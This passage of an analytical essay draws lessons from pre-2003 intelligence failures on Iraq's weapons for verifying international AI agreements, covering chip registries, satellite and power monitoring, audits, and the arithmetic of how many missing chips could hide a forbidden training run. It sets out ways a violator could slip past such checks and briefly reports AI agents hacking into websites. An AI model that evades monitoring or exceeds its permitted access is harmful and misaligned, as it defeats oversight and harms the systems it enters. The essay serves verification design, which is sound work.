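The thousand tonnes of chemical agent came from subtracting one Iraqi figure from another. Iraqi officials had taken the air force document back from an UNSCOM inspector in 1998. When Iraq finally handed it over, Blix welcomed the disclosure, but it added to the weapons that Iraq had to explain. If Iraq had been hiding the bombs, it would have had a good reason to withhold the document, although it was under pressure to produce it because an inspector had already seen it.

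Blix warned the Council in February that it "must not jump to the conclusion" that the thousand tonnes existed, but added that nobody could exclude the possibility. He repeated the warning after the war. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, said that the lack of finds could mean Iraq had either destroyed the items or hidden them well.

Others were less careful. American officials used the January briefing to support their case against Iraq, according to RFE/RL (2003), an American-funded broadcaster. After the war, the US government's news service still referred to "Baghdad's unaccounted for weapons of mass destruction" in *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War* (Aita, 2003). The phrase implies that the weapons existed, but the inspectors' lists showed only that Iraq's figures did not add up.

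Security Council Resolution 1441, passed in November 2002, made it easier to mistake Iraq's failure to comply for strong evidence that it had weapons. The resolution gave Iraq a last chance to comply and demanded its active help. Iraq had to hand over any prohibited items it still had or give convincing evidence that they were gone. If it did neither, it was in breach, even if it had no weapons. An American official could therefore correctly say that Iraq had failed to meet its obligations. But this failure was only modest evidence that weapons existed, because Iraq had secretly destroyed its stocks in 1991 without keeping proper records and would have struggled to prove they were gone.

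Blix said that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had prohibited items nor that it had none. But the commission found that American analysts had "shifted the burden of proof" and wanted evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Iraq's failure to account for its old stocks had also contributed to the analysts' judgement in October 2002 that Iraq definitely had biological weapons.

### What earlier deceptions had taught the analysts

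The agencies had good reasons to doubt a clean inspection. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq was secretly working on a bomb. The American agencies also missed most of that programme. The commission found that discovering what they had missed influenced their assessments throughout the 1990s and afterwards.

By 1994 the agencies' joint committee on nuclear intelligence agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild its nuclear programme in secret, probably with centrifuges, but had not yet begun. Later assessments kept this view of Iraq's aims, although no evidence of a restart appeared. In October 1997 the committee could not say whether Iraq had already started the five to seven years of work it would need to make material for a bomb. In 1998 some informants reported low-level theoretical research, while others said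 that all nuclear work had stopped. In 1999 the committee still had no specific evidence of a restart, but noted that Iraq had a better opportunity to rebuild now that the inspectors had gone.

Husayn Kamil's flight to Jordan in August 1995 damaged trust in inspections as well as in Iraq. Inspectors had been in the country for four years, yet Iraq gave a much fuller account of its nuclear work only after he defected. UNSCOM's work on growth media had already drawn a partial admission from Iraq before he left, but his defection made it easy to conclude, unfairly, that inspectors could learn the truth only from a defector.

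Kamil also told UNSCOM's interviewers in Jordan that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War. The ISG later reached much the same conclusion about the weapons. The American agencies still assumed that Iraq had kept some, so on balance the defection hurt Iraq's credibility despite his statement.

The inspectors' departure in December 1998 left the IAEA and the American agencies with the same gap in their knowledge. ElBaradei said that the IAEA had been confident in 1998 that it had not missed any significant part of the nuclear programme. It reached no conclusion about the years after that, because satellite images could not replace visits. The American agencies, by contrast, assumed that Iraq had both the desire and the opportunity to restart the programme, and from 2001 they interpreted its purchases accordingly.

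Analysts who believed that Iraq was good at hiding things could explain almost any evidence. The commission says that some treated information that contradicted their view as a sign that Iraq was still concealing its programmes. The CIA told policymakers that it had little information on Iraq's weapons, but suggested that this was partly because Iraq had hidden them successfully. Concealment was a reasonable explanation for the lack of evidence, but analysts still needed other evidence that Iraq had something to conceal.

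### The source code-named Curveball

The agencies' belief in mobile biological weapons laboratories was based almost entirely on the claims of one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer they called Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him but would not let the Americans do so, saying he would refuse to speak to them. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports of his statements. He claimed that Iraq had several mobile factories and that one had begun making biological agents as early as 1997.

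The agencies became more confident without getting much better evidence. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, and added that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three such agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units.

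Nobody had properly checked whether Curveball was telling the truth. The Pentagon's service saw its job as passing on his reports and thought the analysts should judge them. The analysts could judge only whether his story was technically plausible and consistent with other reports. A knowledgeable liar could pass that test, so someone still needed to check whether Curveball had been where he claimed.

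There were several warnings:

- In May 2000 an American official met Curveball for a medical test. He noticed that the man had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although German intelligence had said that he spoke none.
- In early 2001 German intelligence reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him.
- In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of his account.

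Curveball said the mobile units used a particular path at one site, but satellite images showed a wall across it. Analysts discounted the images and speculated that the wall might be a temporary structure built to deceive them.

Three other informants each provided one report that seemed to support Curveball. The Pentagon's intelligence service had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, so analysts used it in the October 2002 estimate. Another took back his claims in October 2003. The CIA did not formally withdraw Curveball's own reports until May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

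Curveball's story made Iraq seem more dangerous and the inspections less useful. He said Iraq had made its factories mobile in 1995 to evade inspectors, so anyone who believed him would expect inspectors to find nothing in ordinary buildings. UNMOVIC tried to test the claim by looking for places where mobile units could connect to power and water, but it had about 100 inspectors and no system for random checks on Iraq's roads.

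### What the official inquiries concluded

Five inquiries examined how the agencies and governments had gone wrong. The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004. Five days later, a British inquiry, Lord Butler's Committee of Privy Counsellors, published its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*. A US presidential commission chaired by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb reported in March 2005. The CIA completed an internal review, *Misreading Intentions*, in 2006, and the Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot reported in 2016.

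| Inquiry | What it examined | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee (2004) | American intelligence before the war; it left the use of that intelligence by policymakers to a second phase | Most of the estimate's major judgements overstated the underlying reports or lacked support in them, and analysts had fallen into "group think" |
| Committee of Privy Counsellors (2004) | British intelligence and the government's use of it | Nobody had deliberately distorted the intelligence, but the government had made it carry more weight than it could bear |
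| Silberman–Robb commission (2005) | American intelligence on Iraq and other countries, but not how policymakers used it | Analysts had relied on assumptions and poor sources, and had not admitted how little they knew |
| CIA review (2006) | How analysts had interpreted Iraq's response to inspections | Iraq did deceive inspectors, but analysts misread its reasons |
| Iraq Inquiry (2016) | British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009 | The government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and nobody had seriously examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons |

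The inquiries largely agree, but they were not independent of one another. The Silberman–Robb commission drew on the work of the Senate and Butler committees, and Chilcot had been a member of Butler's. Their members all knew, or had strong grounds to suspect, that the weapons did not exist, which made the warnings easier to recognise.

The inquiries had access to different papers. The White House refused to give the Senate committee the President's Daily Brief, the president's morning intelligence summary. The Silberman–Robb commission saw some of the brief's articles on Iraq. It found that their short format left little room to express doubt, and that repeated articles gave an impression of growing confirmation even when they relied on the same source. Butler's committee asked the British agencies for all the intelligence behind their assessments, including reports they had rejected, and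 compared it with the assessments.

The CIA review is the most useful source on the inspections. Like Braut-Hegghammer, it describes how Iraq's belated disclosures made others more suspicious. Analysts looked for hidden weapons whenever Iraq hid something, and gave too little thought to what else a frightened dictatorship might want to protect. This helps explain why Iraq gained so little from cooperating more in early 2003. The United Nations recorded that some Security Council members saw Iraq's latest steps only as a response to the threat of war. They were probably right about the motive, but a government without weapons would also have responded to that threat.

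### Whether political pressure distorted the judgements

The Silberman–Robb commission found no evidence of political pressure on the agencies' assessments. Every analyst it asked denied changing a judgement for political reasons. The Senate committee also found no evidence that officials tried to make analysts change their conclusions, even though its chairman had publicly invited anyone who had felt such pressure to come forward.

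The history of the assessments supports these findings. The agencies had suspected since the early 1990s, long before George W. Bush became president, that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons. Other major intelligence services also believed that Iraq had such weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme, so disagreement was possible. Its head, Carl Ford, told the commission that he had told senior officials Iraq might not have restarted the programme.

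But the commission's mandate did not allow it to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence. This was a serious limit because Bush and other officials had left out the estimate's qualifications and made definite claims in public. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* quotes the commission's admission that analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom".

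Three Democratic members of the Senate committee argued that officials had pressed analysts more subtly, by repeatedly asking them to revise their judgements. The Department of Energy's reluctance to dissent on the nuclear programme before the war suggests that some people adjusted to what they expected the government to do. So does a CIA official's reply when the American who had met Curveball objected to the use of his claims in Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council. The official said that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

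In 2008, in a later phase of its inquiry, the Senate committee examined the administration's speeches. It found that intelligence generally supported the statements about Iraq's weapons, but that some statements left out disagreements and uncertainty within the agencies. Republicans on the committee disputed parts of this work.

Political pressure cannot explain the basic belief that Iraq had weapons, because that belief came before the push for war and people outside the administration shared it. Pressure may better explain why the agencies were reluctant to reconsider in early 2003. By then an invasion force was gathering, and an analyst who announced serious doubts would have been questioning the main public reason for the invasion.

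### Jervis's defence of the inference

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who advised the CIA and studied intelligence failures, thought the official inquiries overestimated what good analytical technique could have achieved. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the agencies' main conclusion was the most plausible one available. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had lied about all his programmes and was still obstructing inspectors even though this greatly harmed his country. The true explanation, that he had disarmed but would not or could not prove it, seemed much less likely at the time. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

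He still thought they had made serious mistakes. They had given weak reports too much weight because their view seemed plausible, and then counted those reports as further support for it. They had also paid too little attention to the absence of evidence they should have seen if they were right. He doubted that politics had determined their conclusions, but thought the political climate had encouraged excessive certainty.

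The commission agreed that the starting hypothesis was reasonable, but said the agencies "could and should have come much closer" to the truth. The commission and Jervis differ partly in emphasis, since both wanted the agencies to admit more doubt. Jervis's defence works best for October 2002, when there were no inspectors in Iraq. It is harder to apply to March 2003, because by then the inspectors had spent months looking for the evidence whose absence the analysts had neglected.

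### How much a clean inspection should count

How far the agencies should have revised their view depends on how likely the inspections were to detect a hidden weapons programme. The numbers that follow are illustrative and not from any agency. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has such a programme. Of 100 countries like this, 90 would have a programme and 10 would not.

If inspectors have a 70 per cent chance of detecting a programme, they find 63 of the 90 and miss 27. They also find nothing in the 10 countries without one. There are then 37 clean results, of which 27 conceal a programme, so the analyst's belief after a clean result should be 27 out of 37, or about 73 per cent. The same calculation gives very different answers for other detection probabilities:

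| Chance of detecting a programme | Programmes missed, out of 90 | Belief after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90% |
| 20% | 72 | 88% |
| 70% | 27 | 73% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 31% |

Someone who was nearly certain would therefore still be fairly confident after a quite good inspection. That supports Jervis, because an analyst in March 2003 could have taken the inspectors seriously and still thought that Iraq probably had something. The analyst's belief falls most as the inspections get close to complete. Raising the chance of detection from 70 to 95 per cent lowers it by 42 percentage points, whereas raising the chance from zero to 70 per cent lowers it by only 17.

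An analyst who reads the clean result as successful concealment remains 90 per cent confident that Iraq had banned weapons. This is consistent only if the inspectors had no chance of finding anything. If a discovery would have made the analyst more confident, finding nothing must make him at least slightly less confident.

### Why the agencies expected so little from inspectors

The agencies did not publish an estimate of how likely inspectors were to find hidden weapons, but their judgements barely changed, which suggests they treated the chance as close to zero. The inspectors' record gave them some support. Blix told the Council in June 2003 that Iraq had declared nearly all the weapons UNSCOM destroyed, and that neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC had made significant finds of weapons for many years. UNSCOM had been much better at uncovering past programmes than at finding hidden bombs. UNMOVIC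 also had little time, did not use American U-2 surveillance aircraft until mid-February and could question few scientists freely. Blix said that his inspectors did not know "every cave and corner" of Iraq.

Later discoveries confirm that inspectors could miss small things. They never found the bacterial cultures that one official kept until 2003, and they did not know about the Iraqi Intelligence Service's secret laboratories. It was defensible to estimate that inspectors had almost no chance of finding a few vials, or shells scattered among ordinary ammunition.

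But the October estimate described a much larger effort, with renewed chemical production and an expanded biological programme, which would have needed equipment, materials and many workers. UNMOVIC had inspected hundreds of sites without warning and had noticed items as small as a bottle of precursor. It could still have missed a programme, especially one on trucks, but its chance of finding some trace was surely well above zero.

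The case for discounting the inspectors was weakest on nuclear weapons. A uranium enrichment plant is hard to hide, and the IAEA had visited the suspicious new buildings, tested air and water, and examined the aluminium tubes with centrifuge experts. It also had a good record in Iraq, where it had dismantled the old nuclear programme after 1991. The IAEA might have missed a small group of scientists doing calculations, but the agencies thought that Iraq was rebuilding its capacity to enrich uranium.

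The inspectors were also testing the agencies' information. Governments gave UNMOVIC tips about particular sites, and Blix reported in February that one had led to the papers in the scientist's house. Others led to sites with no prohibited items, or with only conventional munitions. Iraq might have moved weapons before the inspectors arrived, but Blix had seen no convincing evidence that it knew they were coming. Each failed tip was therefore some evidence against the informant or image behind it. Butler's committee was surprised that neither the British agencies nor the government had re-evaluated their intelligence as the inspectors kept finding so little.

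## How confidence in AI compliance findings forms

By March 2003 the agencies could have used the results of hundreds of inspections to revise their view of Iraq. Nobody has comparable results for AI, because no state has accepted inspections to verify a limit on the AI systems it develops. As of early December 2026 there were voluntary promises by companies, talks between the United States and China, and proposals for checks that a future agreement might use. The Iraq case is therefore mainly useful for deciding how to design those checks and how much to trust their results.

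### What companies and governments have promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord is a single page of voluntary commitments, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

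Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team tests whether this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator tests it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

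The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies met officials again on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies will also choose and pay these auditors, whereas Iraq could not choose the UN's inspectors, who reported to the Security Council.

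The American government also reviews some advanced models before release, under a voluntary system that Trump ordered in June. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. Without it, outsiders can't judge what a favourable review means.

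The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, the Chinese commerce ministry announced in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. According to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

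*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the talks to cover methods for testing advanced models before release. The two sides set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard in any case, because the evidence would be inside military command systems that neither state is likely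 to open.

These arrangements may still be useful, but none of them limits what either state may build. The incident channel will carry only what the sender chooses to report, so silence on it will not show that nothing has happened. A treaty that would set limits also looks distant. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

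### What the proposed checks would observe

Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might verify a treaty on AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers three tasks: finding the computers used for AI, checking that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a model's safety test results are authentic. It uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to verify it directly.

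| Check | What it would observe | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Each chip's identity, owner and declared location | Chips sold before the registry began; customers using a chip remotely |
| Satellite images and power data | Large buildings with heavy cooling and electricity use | Small or disguised sites; what the chips are computing |
| Training records | The runs that a developer declares | Runs that the developer leaves out |
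| On-site inspectors and evaluators | Equipment in the building and the behaviour of the model they test | Other buildings; other versions of the model |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for agreements and asked at what size of violation each kind of check would stop working. They think inspectors could watch declared chips and track new ones fairly reliably, but that finding hidden chips becomes intractable as fewer are needed for a violation.

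The case for tracking new chips depends on how few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Iraq's weapons programmes had drawn on far more suppliers, so in this respect chips are better suited to import controls than fermenters or pumps were.

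Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it searched only for large sites and used public sources. Inspectors with legal powers could do better, but a registry would still start with an uncertain inventory, much as UNSCOM's accounts did.

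Satellites are good at finding the largest data centres. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on how to verify compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below this, a data centre's cooling equipment becomes harder to distinguish from that of an ordinary building.

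A state could also try to hide a large data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible under water, but only in demanding conditions. The main obstacle is the amount of hands-on maintenance that large training runs need. Heat would probably reveal an underwater centre only in very shallow or calm water, and listening for it would depend on the inspectors' rights of access. Satellites would have a better chance of detecting the construction work.

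To check training records, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Small differences would not necessarily mean fraud, because identical calculations on AI chips can give slightly different answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers how to control this variation and how to count operations when some are duplicates. An exact match would show that the declared run took place, but not that it was the only one.

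Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of where chips are, but only two include financial intelligence. Leaving it out looks like a mistake, because bank transfers and contracts gave the Iraq Survey Group some of its best evidence. A buyer can hide a small data centre from a satellite, but still has to pay for the chips, the building and the electricity.

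### How large a gap could hide a violation

Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips, each able to sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training. An agreement forbids any training run of more than 10^25 operations. Inspectors cannot account for some of the chips and want to know whether the missing ones could have been used for a forbidden run.

The calculation multiplies the number of missing chips by their speed and by the time available. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so 1,000 missing chips could carry out about 3 × 10^24 operations in that time.

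| Share missing | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Time needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 289 days |
| 2% | 2,000 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 145 days |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 58 days |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 29 days |

A gap must be at least about 3.2 per cent to hide a forbidden run of 90 days by itself, so a gap of 5 per cent could hide one but a gap of 1 per cent could not. For a run lasting a year, the threshold falls to 0.8 per cent, so inspectors who tolerate a 1 per cent gap could miss a violation if the developer is willing to take that long.

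Frequent counting does not solve this if the same chips stay missing. Suppose inspectors count every 90 days and find a gap of 1 per cent each time. Each count looks reassuring, but after three counts the missing chips could have completed 9.3 × 10^24 operations, and they would pass the limit 19 days later. Inspectors therefore need to add up all the operations the missing chips could have completed since the gap first appeared.

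The calculation gives the most that the missing chips could have done. It assumes they all work, are close enough together to train one model and belong to somebody who wants to break the rules. Some would probably be broken, scattered or listed wrongly instead. The calculation can therefore rule out a violation if few enough chips are missing, but a large number of missing chips doesn't show that a violation took place.

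A developer could also use chips that inspectors can account for to help reach the limit. All 100,000 chips together would reach it in less than three days. With 1 per cent missing, the other 99,000 could carry out about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the limit equals only about 3 per cent of their work. If the usage logs left out 2.3 per cent of that work, and the developer combined it with the output of the missing chips, the total would reach 10^25 operations. Neither gap would be enough alone, so inspectors who assess the chip count and the usage logs separately could miss this.

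The limit may also need to change. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that dangerous capabilities may require less computation over time. If better methods achieved the same result with 3 × 10^24 operations, the 1,000 missing chips would need only 87 days.

### Diverted chips and missing records

The embargo made Iraq hide many kinds of purchases, which showed that evading a purchase control does not prove a prohibited use. The same reasoning can already be applied to some direct evidence about AI chips.

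On 16 November 2026 the American government announced tighter rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rules show that American officials take this route seriously, but not how many chips Chinese companies have used that way. The Straits Times also mentions alleged smuggling of advanced chips, which is a separate problem because rented chips stay where the registry lists them and smuggled ones do not.

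Neither route shows what the user did with the chips. The dimensions of Iraq's aluminium tubes at least gave a clue to their purpose, but a company training a forbidden AI model could order the same chips as one training a permitted model. A diverted chip is therefore better evidence of capacity than of use.

China objects to the American export rules and has not agreed to them, so a Chinese company that evades them may break American law but does not break a promise that China made. Such cases would not prove that China would cheat on an agreement it had signed. They would have some bearing on whether China could enforce one, because the customs officers and companies that let chips through might also have to run the registry.

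A lack of purchases is ambiguous too. American rules allow China to buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, but TechRadar quotes Bessent as seeing "a paucity of orders". He attributed this to Chinese efforts to build their own chips. That is plausible, but buyers might also order fewer H200s if they could rent better chips abroad.

Iraq's old munitions showed that missing records are not the same as hidden stock. Likewise, the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not trace to particular owners are not all hidden. The figures attribute 1.12 million of them to China as a whole, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for secret data centres. But the number of untraced chips depends on an estimate of the world total,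 and a 1 per cent error in that estimate would change it by about 200,000.

A registry could avoid some of Iraq's difficulties by recording how chips leave service. The draft superintelligence agreement suggests that governments could buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site. The certificate would also protect honest owners, because a company that had thrown away 1,000 dead chips without one could be in Iraq's position after 1991, unable to prove they were gone.

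Iraq's destroyed warheads left fragments that inspectors could look for, but a company that deletes an AI model has nothing comparable to show. Even a genuine deletion log doesn't rule out that someone copied the model first. An agreement that required proof of deletion could leave an honest company unable to comply, so it would be better to verify where models run.

### What a clean result would be worth

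The agencies could easily dismiss UNMOVIC's results because they had never stated how likely it was to find a hidden programme. AI inspectors could avoid this by publishing, before they begin, how likely they are to detect a violation, which is fairly easy for a chip registry.

Suppose inspectors pick 300 of the 100,000 registered chips at random and ask to see each one. If 1 per cent are missing, the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If 5 per cent are missing, 59 checks are enough for the same chance. On average, 300 checks would find three missing chips in the first case and 15 in the second, which would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

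These figures hold only if the inspectors choose the chips themselves and the owner can't swap chips or fake their identities. They also cover only registered chips, just as UNSCOM's tags covered only the equipment it knew about.

The probability of detecting an undeclared data centre depends heavily on its size. Satellites would probably notice a conventional one with 100,000 chips, but could easily miss one with 5,000, which would use around 5 megawatts. In the example above, those 5,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 58 days. Finding no undeclared data centres by satellite would therefore be good evidence against a very large project but poor evidence against a forbidden run.

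Auditors could also measure their detection rate by experiment. A company might secretly plant 50 harmless breaches of its own rules, such as unlogged training jobs, and see how many the auditor finds. If the auditor caught 45, its detection rate for breaches of that kind would be about 90 per cent. Someone trying to deceive the auditor might hide breaches better than the people planting the tests, so this would probably be an upper estimate. It would still be more informative than an auditor's general assurance that the controls work.

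The need for a detection probability follows from how evidence works, whether or not AI resembles Iraq. The Iraq case is evidence that experienced analysts can ignore this need if nobody makes them state a number. The detection rates of real AI audits are unknown because the first audits under the accord have not yet taken place.

### Capability, activity and intent

Iraq could have made mustard gas within months, was not making it, and had a ruler who may have wanted to. A report that combined these findings on capability, activity and intent into one judgement would have misled its readers. AI inspectors would also need to assess the three separately. If they could not account for 5,000 of a developer's chips, they would know only that the developer might have had the hardware for a forbidden training run. To show that a run took place, they would need logs, power data, witnesses or the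 model itself. They would need further evidence to tell whether managers had ordered it or an employee had acted alone.

A model's capability requires a separate finding, because a developer could stay below the limit on computation and still produce a dangerous model, or exceed it and produce a poor one. On-site evaluators can test what a model does, but they need to know that it is the version the company uses. They also need to test it with the tools the company gives it, since a model that can run programs and search the internet may be able to do much more than one that only answers questions.

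AI systems can also act in ways that their developers did not intend. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. This happened whether or not OpenAI wanted it to. In a loose parallel, Iraqi officials sometimes obstructed inspectors after Saddam had changed his policy. Those officials could explain their reasons afterwards, but an AI agent's account of its own actions may be less reliable.

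Intent would matter most between governments. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government could send that assurance through the new incident channel, but one that had ordered an attack would probably send the same message. The assurance would be more credible if it came with technical records that the other side could check.

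### Getting dissent to the people who decide

Under the accord, each company's internal team and auditor both report to a board committee, so a manager who dislikes their findings should not be able to bury them. But the four layers end at that committee. A government relying on the accord might hear only what the company chose to tell it, even about disagreements between the internal team and the auditor.

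The Iraq case suggests that dissent needs to reach decision-makers with an explanation of which evidence is in dispute and who is qualified to judge it. The State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme reached senior officials, but they still made definite claims in public. If nine reviewers accepted a company's chip count and the one who had checked the serial numbers did not, reporting a vote of nine to one would be misleading.

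Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined include protection for whistleblowers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers how to protect them from suppression by their own state. Whistleblowers could reveal a site too small to spot by satellite. But Curveball's case shows the danger of relying on an unchecked source. A whistleblower's claim about a hidden data centre should be easier to check than Curveball's story was, provided inspectors can visit the building quickly, because they could count the chips inside.

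These suggestions about dissent rest almost entirely on analogy. We don't yet know how a board or a government will react when an auditor tells it that a valuable model has failed.

### Where the comparison with Iraq breaks down

Software is much easier to copy than a weapon. Iraq would have needed engines, fuel and a factory to turn one missile into a thousand, but a thief can copy a stolen AI model as often as storage allows. Running one copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Inspectors with a perfect chip registry could therefore confirm that a state had carried out no forbidden training run and still not know that it had obtained a forbidden model from someone else.

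AI hardware gives inspectors a greater advantage than Iraq's equipment did. Bacterial cultures can grow from a vial, and Iraq could build its own fermenters, but AI chips come from a handful of very complex factories. This advantage may not last if China builds its own supply chain, because inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect secret chip factories to become more feasible as the computation needed for a violation falls, but not in the next few years.

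Findings about AI will also go out of date faster. Iraq's industry decayed or recovered over years, so a report that the country had no uranium enrichment plant could remain useful for some time and had little need for an expiry date. A developer can make a model more capable within months by training it further or giving it better tools, so each AI finding should specify the version tested and the date after which it no longer applies.

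The biggest difference is coercion. Iraq accepted inspectors after a military defeat and readmitted them under threat of invasion. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and vetoes on the Security Council, and nobody could force either to accept inspectors. Each would agree to inspections only if it thought they served its interests, and each could end them.

Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave such questions out and assess only whether the checks are technically possible. Their confidence about declared data centres assumes that inspectors have continuous physical access and that someone can shut down a site as a last resort. A government that agreed to this might still refuse it during a crisis. Inspectors would then struggle to tell whether the government was hiding a violation or protecting the military and commercial secrets that data centres hold. UNSCOM had the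 same difficulty when Saddam's guards closed sites that held information about where he slept.

The inspections of Iraq went only one way. If American and Chinese inspectors worked in each other's data centres, each government would learn how often its own side's records go missing for mundane reasons. An American official who knew that American companies had lost track of 1 per cent of their chips might then be slower to assume that a similar Chinese gap meant a secret programme.
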